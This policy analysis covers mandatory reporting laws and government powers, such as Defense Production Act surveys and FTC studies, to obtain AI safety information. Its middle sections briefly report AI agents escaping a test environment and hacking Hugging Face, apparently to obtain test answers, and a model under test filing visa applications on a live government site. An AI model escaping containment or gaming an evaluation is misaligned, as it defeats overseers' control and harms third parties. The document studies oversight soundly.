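# Mandatory reporting laws as a basis for government requests for AI safety information

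## How a reporting law turns a request into a duty

A mandatory reporting law requires private parties to give a public body specified information by a deadline, usually with a penalty for failing to comply. Drug makers, nuclear operators and listed companies have worked under such laws for decades. Since 2023, governments have begun to apply them to the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The European Union has done this through its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois through state laws, while the US federal government relied for a time on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute about industry and national defence. The laws differ considerably in reach, but each gives officials a legal right to some information about AI models that they could previously only request.

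### What governments want to know, and who knows it

US Executive Order 14110, a presidential order from October 2023 that is no longer in force, is a fair example of what officials want to know. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), companies had to notify the government of current or planned work on very large models and report how they protected the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run). They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it. Later laws added reporting on incidents and on the use of models inside the company that trained them.

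In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list questions that regulators could ask about internal use. These cover which tasks the models perform, whether they run without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested if a model can fool its monitors. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, adds hardware stockpiles to the list and warns that without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

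AI companies hold nearly all of this information. They know what data went into training, what safety problems turned up and how the model did on internal tests, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) they leave much of it undisclosed. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct it, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Outsiders can learn something about a released model from user complaints and researchers' tests, but Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where the regulator keeps inspectors on site, and with medicines, where the regulator sees trial protocols and results before and during testing.

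Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including intellectual property, competition and model security. Silence can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Charnock and colleagues think developers could address most of these concerns by publishing redacted summaries and sending the details to regulators through secure channels. They concede that redaction would not remove the worry that regulators will dislike what they read.

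An incident in July 2026 showed how much depends on companies' willingness to disclose. Agents running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of offensive cyber skills and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) bases its account on what the two companies chose to disclose. Several jurisdictions already had incident-reporting duties by then, but according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of this and similar events only through independent research and the disclosures of AI firms, their victims and government evaluators.

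### Why a request needs a statute behind it

A public agency has the powers that a legislature gives it. If no statute authorises a demand for information, the demand is legally a request, however it is worded, and the company may decline. When the U.S. Department of Justice reviewed federal agencies' powers to compel documents and testimony, its definition covered powers "that Congress has granted", whatever they were called.

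*United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) is a good illustration. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair trade practices, had won a court decree against salt producers, who then filed reports to show that they were complying. About four years later, the Commission ordered further, highly detailed reports. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, it did not apply to the court first, and neither the decree nor the section of the statute behind the original order provided for such a demand. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order because another section of the same statute authorised the Commission to require special reports. The Court's three-part test requires that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, that the demand not be too indefinite, and that the information be reasonably relevant. The Court added that agencies may check that a corporation is obeying the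 law, so an agency need not suspect a breach before it asks.

Firms seldom succeed in resisting a demand for information once an agency has the legal authority to make it. In criminal investigations, courts must enforce administrative subpoenas (orders to produce documents or testimony that an agency issues without a judge) if they meet the statute's requirements and are reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*. The legal text *Agency Power to Investigate* reports that firms rarely challenge agencies' investigative demands in court and usually lose when they do. Most of the argument over AI reporting is therefore about whether a statute covers the request.

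In the autumn of 2026, US federal law still did not require AI companies to answer most questions about safety. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour. Existing rules apply in particular cases, for instance when a listed company suffers a cyber incident that matters to investors, but a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately. However, the incident practices that three federal agencies published days later were voluntary, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The head of the force, Jay Clayton, was still only considering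 mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Companies often answer without compulsion. Anthropic itself told the government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, but it decided when to tell the government and how much to disclose.

### Four instruments

Where a statute does exist, it usually works through one or more of four instruments.

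- An **industrial base survey** is a compulsory questionnaire by which the US government assesses industries relevant to national defence. It can put the same questions to many companies at once.
- A **periodic report** is information that a company must send at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong.
- An **incident report** is information that a company must send within a deadline after a defined event.
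- An **information request** is a demand addressed to a named company for specified documents or answers by a set date.

The main difference between surveys or information requests and periodic or incident reports is who has to act first. An official must think of a question before sending a survey or request. The law itself requires the reports, so officials can learn from them about things they had not thought to ask about, provided that the legislature foresaw that kind of thing.

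### The chain from authority to sanction

Any of these instruments works only if the law specifies the authority for the demand, whom it covers, what triggers the duty, what the company must say, to whom, by when, how the answer is checked, and what happens if the company fails to comply. A gap in any one of these can make the rest ineffective.

Officials have trouble showing that a reporting law covers models that stay inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe the usual order of regulation, in which officials establish that an activity falls under the law, compel disclosure, assess compliance and then enforce. For internal models this order is circular, because officials cannot demand the facts that would show that the law applies, such as the model's size and what it does, until they have shown that it applies. A US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act,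 would let officials obtain code, training data and model weights on request, but they would first have to know which company to approach. New York's law deals with part of the problem by requiring large developers to register, but California's law has no register.

The usefulness of a report depends on when it arrives and who receives it. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, and both shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines don't help when a company is slow to discover an incident. Hoefer cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what the agency receiving companies' assessments of internal use may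 pass on, although the federal government would take the lead on a threat to national security.

Checking what companies report is the weakest part of the process. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either the California or the New York law for officials to independently verify those reports. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, according to Merken and Scarcella. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A duty can also take effect before regulators can enforce it. The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products) began in August 2025, a year before the European Commission's power to enforce them.

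### Training compute as the entry test

To decide whom a law covers, legislators need a measure that a company can calculate before anyone knows what a model can do. Several have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 5,300 such chips would need ten weeks to perform 10^25 operations, and 10^26 would require 53,000 chips for the same time. Real training runs need more chips because they fall short of the rated speed.

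The AI Act uses the lower figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the class with systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm that brings extra duties. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision. Executive Order 14110 used 10^26, and so does California. The gap between the two figures matters in practice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives these values for some well-known models, partly from their developers and partly from estimates by the research group Epoch AI:

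| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate compute before training starts, and it rises with cost, so small firms stay out of scope. They do not claim that compute measures danger, and they would base the choice of safeguards on closer tests of what a model can do.

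The case against the thresholds has grown since May 2024. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews ways to reach high capability below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. The most awkward for regulators is using more computation when the model answers (inference) instead of when it learns. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The thresholds in the AI Act and the 2023 order do not address inference. The lower threshold, 10^25 operations, may also soon cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update,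 although the Act requires it to amend the figure when necessary.

Nobody independently checks the compute figure a developer reports. Heim and Koessler list external verification among the advantages of using training compute as a measure, because cloud companies could confirm how much a customer used. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the AI Act nor the 2023 order set up a technical means to confirm that a reported figure is accurate or that a company has disclosed every relevant run. A developer could hide a run of 10^25 operations by spreading it over clusters too small for any proposed registration rule. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that the hardware would cost $31 million, rising to $3.8 billion for a run of 10^26, which is a real obstacle for most developers.

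### One question, asked five ways

Suppose an official asks a developer what its last cyber evaluation showed. Such an evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

If the official simply asks, the company may withhold everything, despite its earlier promises. In 2023 leading developers told the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities, as quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company will "aim to share" relevant information with governments once a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and that this "may include" evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that passage half marks because it is vague.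 The passage would not cover an evaluation with a worrying but manageable result. A false answer is riskier than none, since the FTC can pursue companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems. Arnold and Llerena also note that, perversely, a company that volunteers details draws more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

An agency can use a survey to put the question directly to every developer covered, and the 2023 order came close to this when it called for red-team results. How much a company can leave out depends on how the survey is worded. If the form calls for results, the company may be able to satisfy it with a score and a paragraph, without disclosing the transcripts, the number of attempts, or the safeguards that testers had switched off. Tests finished after the company submits the form go unreported until the next survey, if there is one.

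The periodic reports required by California and New York give the government only an indirect answer. Large developers must send quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Kwon and Casper stress that the statutes don't require evaluation data, methods or logs. A company might report a poor cyber result in one sentence, or omit it if it judged that the result did not bear on catastrophic risk. The model may also have changed since the assessment. A developer can assess a model in January, fine-tune it daily through February, and disclose none of the changes if its own criteria don't count them as large enough.

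A high score on a hacking evaluation does not by itself require a developer to file an incident report. The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth, according to Arnold and Llerena, requires that the model deceive its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. They doubted that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions, and California officials later said, according to GovAI, that it fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI therefore did not have to report to California a cyber evaluation that ended in a real break-in at another company, though it did notify the EU authorities. If the duty had applied, the state laws would have required little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI could have left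 out how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had and how long the breach went unnoticed.

Officials can learn the most through an information request, because they can name the model and the test and require the full results by a certain day. The company can then withhold only what falls outside the terms of the request or what the law protects. The Commission sent requests about safety and security measures to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, in late August 2026 and was reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). However, a company can answer a vague request vaguely, and if it is asked about its released model, it has no reason to mention that an unreleased one did better on the same test. Kwon and Casper's main reservation about powers exercised on request is that officials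 must already know what to ask for and whom to ask. They may learn this from a line in a quarterly summary or a short incident notice.

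## Compulsory surveys under the US Defense Production Act

In January 2024 the US government used the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to answer questions, and that September it proposed asking them every quarter. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, with weapons and materials in mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President make companies put government orders first, Title III lets him pay them to expand supplies that national defence needs, and Title VII contains definitions and supporting powers. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the President collect information about what American industry can produce, which he needs to use the first two titles well.

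### What section 705 allows

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555 under the heading *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, gives the President the power to demand information. Executive Order 13603 delegates this power to the Department of Commerce, which has delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau that also runs US export controls. The power covers "any person", so a firm can receive a demand even if it sells nothing to the military.

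The President may, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require information and reports, make people keep records, inspect their books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. A questionnaire is therefore one of the milder uses of the section. Its wording would also let an official visit a data centre or read a developer's test logs. For AI, BIS relied on written answers, and its proposal had no provision for inspections.

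Information collected under section 705 must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the Act, and the President has discretion to judge whether it is. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this covers studies of how well US industry can support the national defence. BIS cannot use section 705 to collect AI safety information merely because it would help the government make good AI policy, so it has to connect the information to one of the Act's purposes.

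The Act also requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that, before an inquiry starts, a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose and no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. If a person defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. The next section of the Act lets the President seek an injunction against violations generally, and wilful refusal is a crime. A company can usually supply certified copies instead of original documents, and it can ask for confidential treatment for what it submits.

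### How an ordinary survey works

An industrial base survey normally starts when the Department of Defense, one of the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security or NASA asks BIS to study the condition of an industry. BIS describes this process in its proposed AI rule (Federal Register, 2024).

Once officials have decided the study's purpose, BIS prepares a questionnaire. Most of the questions are standard and cover employment, finances, supply chains, production, research spending and competition. BIS may add a few for the particular industry or the agency that requested the study. The form must carry a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork. Without one, the government cannot penalise anyone for failing to respond. BIS has a standing approval that covers these surveys.

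BIS then sends the form to companies, which must answer it. The number of companies surveyed depends on the size of the industry. BIS staff use the answers to compare the industry's performance with benchmarks and to warn other agencies when the country is losing the ability to make something. The answers stay confidential in most circumstances.

These surveys have usually supported one-off studies. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock 2024), from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, describes the studies as time-limited efforts that end in a long assessment document. The Bureau of Industry and Security produced one on the AI industry in 1994. A single study works tolerably well for an industry whose factories change slowly, but an AI developer may train and replace a model before officials have finished reading the assessment.

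### Executive Order 14110 and the first AI survey

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and evading human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards to stop users from reaching those abilities.

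Under the second instruction, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This could include a cloud company that trained no models of its own.

BIS sent its first AI survey on January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported the new duty three days later. BIS later described the survey as collecting the information the order called for. For models, that meant training, weights and red-team results, plus an open category for other safety information and for activities or risks of concern to national security. The companies' answers are confidential, so outsiders know only which subjects the survey covered.

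Officials probably learned more from the first survey about companies' plans for the next generation of models than about the models the public was using. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, and it thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models.

### What the proposed rule required

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed making the one-off survey an ongoing requirement by adding a new section to its survey regulations, and invited comments until October 11. The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered foreign developers with no presence in the country.

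Either of two activities would have triggered a report: a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

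The model and cluster thresholds cover different companies. At its rated speed, a cluster just large enough to report would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Building one would take roughly 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, six times as many as a developer would need to complete the same run in ten weeks. A developer could therefore cross the model threshold on a cluster that it never had to report, while a company with a very large cluster would have to report it even if it trained only small models.

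The rule defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning, but it did not explain whether a company should count the operations used for fine-tuning toward the original run's total. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and reward, the total would exceed the threshold but neither stage would exceed it alone. BIS would have needed to settle this question before developers could apply the rule consistently.

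A covered company would have had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the reportable activities it planned for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to correct an answer that BIS found incomplete and seven days to clarify one, although it could have asked for longer to clarify. After its activities fell below the thresholds, the company would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing to report.

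The questions had to cover the four subjects in the order, but BIS could add others. In explaining the rule, BIS singled out red-team results on four dangers: a model's ability to help non-state actors develop or use biological weapons, to discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, to influence real or virtual events, and to replicate itself. The rule required companies to report such tests but not to carry them out. A developer that had tested nothing would have had no results to send, though BIS could have added a question asking why.

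The proposal used the survey power to combine a periodic report, the quarterly email, with a follow-up that was close to an information request. Officials would have learned of a planned model before they knew enough to ask about it, and could then have asked about it in detail. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split equally among 15 companies, that would have been about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

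### One developer over two quarters

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the beginning of 2025 and a California developer planned a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations starting on May 1. It rents a cluster rated at 6 × 10^19 operations a second and achieves half that speed, so training takes about 58 days and finishes on June 28. The developer must report the run, although the cluster is below the reporting threshold. The dates on which BIS writes to the company are assumptions, and the other dates follow from the proposed rule.

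| Date in 2025 | What BIS does | What the developer sends |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | | An email notice of the May run and any other reportable activity planned before October 15 |
| April 22 | Sends its questions | |
| May 22 | | Training plans, protections for the training process, who will own and hold the weights, and how it will guard them |
| May 29 | Finds the answer on weight security incomplete | |
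| June 12 | | A corrected answer |
| June 16 | Asks which cloud staff can reach the weights | |
| June 23 | | A clarification |
| July 15 | | A notice covering the completed run and any new activity planned before January 15 |
| July 22 | Sends new questions | |
| August 21 | | Red-team results for the finished model, the safeguards added since, and any changes in security |

The company's May answers contain no red-team results for the new model because training began only three weeks earlier, so BIS learns who has the weights before it learns what the model can do. The seven-day clarification is useful here because the company's first answer may be technically complete but still omit what officials need to know.

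The proposed rule would have let the developer release the model before answering BIS. A launch on August 4, 17 days before the red-team results were due, would have been lawful under it. The rule also would not have given BIS power to stop the launch if the results were alarming. Because reporting was quarterly, a run could also start before BIS was notified. If the developer had decided on the May run on April 20, its first notice would not have been due until July 15, after training had ended.

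The July entry in the table depends on a generous reading of the proposal. BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that companies would report activities that had occurred during the quarter as well as those they planned, but the regulation itself required them to identify activities planned for the next six months. A developer with no further large runs planned might have argued that it could confirm it had nothing to report. BIS would then have received no notice to prompt its questions just when the red-team results were ready, and a final rule would have needed to close that gap.

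### Whether section 705 reached this far

Critics attacked the reporting requirements as soon as the order appeared. Several prominent Republican officials said that the Act gave no authority for them, and people on both sides expected a lawsuit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, argued in its comment on the rule that the Act is an emergency statute, which the government should not use outside emergencies for purposes unconnected with defence production. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush made a similar objection after signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, when he opposed using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies.

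The text of section 705 favours BIS on whether it can require continuing reports. The section mentions reports and record-keeping as well as information, and it lets the President act by regulation, which normally sets lasting rules. The 2003 sentence on industry studies uses the word "includes", so it does not limit the power to those studies. Bullock found nothing in the Act that would prevent a survey from running indefinitely, although the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies.

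Companies have a better argument under the requirement that officials define an inquiry's scope and purpose before beginning it. Bullock noted with approval that BIS could change what information it requested and how it used that information as AI developed, but this flexibility is harder to reconcile with the requirement. BIS could have met the objection by defining the purpose of each quarter's questions. Otherwise, a company might have challenged a particular question without having to argue that quarterly reporting as a whole was unlawful.

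The dispute over "national defense" is harder to settle. The Act's definition covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and directly related activities. The Congressional Research Service notes that a second sentence adds emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. On this basis, BIS argued that defence manufacturers will need advanced models in aircraft, signals equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government must know who is building them and whether to stimulate more development. BIS said the government must also know whether the models are reliable enough for uses in which an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It added that adversaries may use the same models to develop weapons, and that the defence industry has to prepare for that.

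BIS's case was strongest on cyber capabilities and the theft of weights, which bear directly on infrastructure and on the models that the military might use. The case is weaker for safety in general. A model that gives consumers bad medical advice may have a serious fault, but the fault's connection to defence production is remote. The proposed rule could have reached such faults because its open category covered any information on the safety and reliability of these models. BIS would have had to argue that unreliable models are unreliable for the military too. That is plausible, but the same argument would apply to almost any important technology.

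That breadth troubles critics of the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) says that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by steadily widening the definition of national defence. Bullock cites the same history in support of the rule, noting that presidents have used the Act to supply natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and to block acquisitions that would have given Chinese companies stakes in American chip firms. These examples show that the Act reaches beyond arms production, but not that section 705 supports indefinite reporting. The acquisitions are particularly weak evidence because the Congressional Research Service treats the committee that reviews foreign investment as generally separate from the rest of the Act.

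Bullock nevertheless concluded that the legal objections were unsound and that the critics' policy arguments were stronger. He quoted a 2021 paper by the former federal judge Jamie Baker, who found that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also predicted, however, that using it on AI companies would provoke a challenge.

Bullock thought a challenge unlikely because the plaintiff would probably have to be one of the companies subject to the rule, and the leading ones had not objected to it in principle. Anthropic's comment asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, changes to some definitions and secure handling of the responses. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither opposed compulsory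 reporting itself. Their comments are good evidence that a lawsuit was not imminent, but they do not settle the legal question. Companies that already shared similar information voluntarily had little reason to sue over a few emails a year, but they might have objected to more intrusive questions.

### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had adopted a final rule, so the quarterly notices it had proposed never became compulsory. No court had ruled on whether section 705 authorized them. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the proposed rule soon, but had also warned that a new administration might scrap it.

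The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers but left the survey power intact. BIS had cited the Act, Executive Order 13603 and the 2023 order as authority for the rule. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described Executive Order 13603 as the basis on which agencies exercised the President's powers under the Act. BIS could therefore send AI developers another one-off survey without a new executive order about AI, if it met the conditions in section 705. It would have to issue a final rule to make quarterly reports compulsory.

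Section 705 is set to expire on a fixed date, along with most of the Act, under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes for five years and sometimes for a few months. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then moved the expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

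The latest extension came in a larger spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft dated August 2, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows that the House considered a motion to accept the Senate's version of the bill, H.R. 6500, and the President signed it on September 2. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentions extensions for many programmes but does not name the Defense Production Act. However, The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that the President used the Act's financial incentives on October 22, which would make little sense if they had expired in September. On this evidence, section 705 was in force in the autumn of 2026 and due to expire on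 December 11.

In late October Congress still had to decide what would follow. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) listed three options as the most likely for the laws expiring that day: a large year-end package, another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027, or a mixture of the two. H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence, which would make questions about biological risks easier to justify, and set up a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI. The changes that the Congressional Research Service describes do not include a reporting duty for AI developers.

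If the Act lapses again, BIS might claim that it can still demand information, because section 705 gives the President its powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the termination clause ends section 705 along with most of Title VII, and any demand must still serve the administration of an Act whose main powers have expired. The two-year clause fits best with investigating how companies behaved while the Act was in force. Companies that received a new AI survey during a lapse would have an obvious ground for resisting it.

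The federal AI measures that attracted attention in 2026 relied on means other than compulsory surveys. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June, called for a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised the process for having no published criteria and no legal basis beyond government pressure. For its 2024 proposal, by contrast, BIS published its thresholds, deadlines and main questions, and invited companies to object. But BIS would have received written answers, whereas reviewers under the 2026 order can examine the model itself. Section 705 might also allow BIS to examine models, since it mentions the inspection of "property", but BIS did not make that claim in its AI proposal.

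Emil Michael, a senior defence official and member of the Super Intelligence Force, has also threatened in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative AI companies, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. De Mooy also describes two bills. One would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for the most capable systems, and the other would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the government to know more about how far AI companies have automated their own research. BIS could ask about this in a section 705 survey, and it could link the answers to the country's industrial capacity more easily than it could link the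 safety of a consumer chatbot.

If BIS ran a new survey, a developer could argue that another "responsible agency" already has the data and that BIS must look there first. This argument hardly arose in 2024, but California now collects quarterly risk summaries from large developers. BIS could reasonably reply that those summaries need not include the underlying test results.

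## Survey and information powers in other fields of regulation

Questions under section 705 must serve national defence. Other regulators can compel answers to protect consumers, drivers or children, and some have already questioned AI developers. A regulator with the power to study a market can question companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. A power to investigate lets it gather evidence on whether someone has broken the law. Under a safety reporting duty, companies must report incidents without being asked.

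The FTC can both study and investigate. The US road-safety regulator has imposed a reporting duty on makers of automated vehicles. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has one broad power that covers both studies and investigations. The European Commission asked for a study power in 2017 and did not get it.

### Studies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act

The FTC required the special reports in the *Morton Salt* case under Section 6(b). As codified, the provision lets the FTC order companies to file "annual or special" reports, or written answers to specific questions, about their organisation, business, conduct, practices and management. The FTC chooses the form, sets a reasonable deadline and can require answers under oath.

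In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) explains that a company can petition to limit or quash an order. The full Commission decides the petition, so the company first has to persuade the body that issued the order. If the company still does not answer the order, the FTC can send a notice of default, and penalties accrue daily after 30 days. The FTC can also ask a federal court to order compliance.

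The FTC first used this power on leading AI developers in January 2024, when it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to explain their investments and partnerships. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to the FTC's announcement. The questions covered the terms of the deals, the reasons for them, their effect on competition and the cloud companies' influence over the developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC's staff report, found that the cloud companies had gained equity, consultation rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their partners' cloud services.

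The study's questions covered who influenced decisions to develop and launch products, but not whether the products were safe. OpenAI or Anthropic could have answered every question fully without mentioning a red-team test. The companies kept supplying information until September 2024, and the report came out in January 2025, a year after the orders.

In September 2025 the FTC announced that it had voted 3–0 to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) comes much closer to a safety questionnaire. For each product, a company that had built the underlying model itself had to describe how it had trained, red-teamed and audited that model. Every company had to list the safeguards it had considered before launch and explain why it had rejected any of them. Other questions covered the thresholds a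 version had to meet, the job title of whoever approved its release, and how the company looked for harm afterwards. A company official had to swear to the answers.

The order also applied to companion products that a company was "developing or plans to deploy" in the United States, so it could cover an unreleased model, but only if the model was connected to a companion product. A developer that kept a powerful coding model for its own engineers would not have had to mention it.

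Companies had 14 days to tell FTC staff which information they lacked and 45 days to file the report. Answers had to cover the period from January 2022 to the date of full compliance, and the order did not require updates after that.

The public waits much longer than agency staff for the information. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that these studies often take years to produce a report. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told the news service MLex (2026) that the agency had chosen the chatbot firms selectively "because we didn't want this thing to last forever". He worried that the industry would have changed by the time the report was published. The report was still forthcoming nine months after the orders (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

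Agencies also have a procedural reason to keep studies small. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies generally needs approval from the White House budget office, as BIS does for its surveys. The FTC sent one set of AI orders to five companies and another to seven.

A study that covers only a few companies can miss the ones that matter. In July 2024 the FTC questioned eight intermediaries that helped other businesses set personalised prices. In October 2026 it sent new orders to nine companies that set such prices themselves. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026), the agency said the earlier study had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions". An AI study could have the same gap if it covered chatbot sellers but not the companies that train the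 models.

Confidentiality rules also limit how much the answers can improve safety. The FTC may publish information in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Section 6(f) lets it share such material with law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential, but has no similar exception for a technical body that tests AI models. The people in government best qualified to assess a red-team result might therefore not receive it.

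### The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI laboratories

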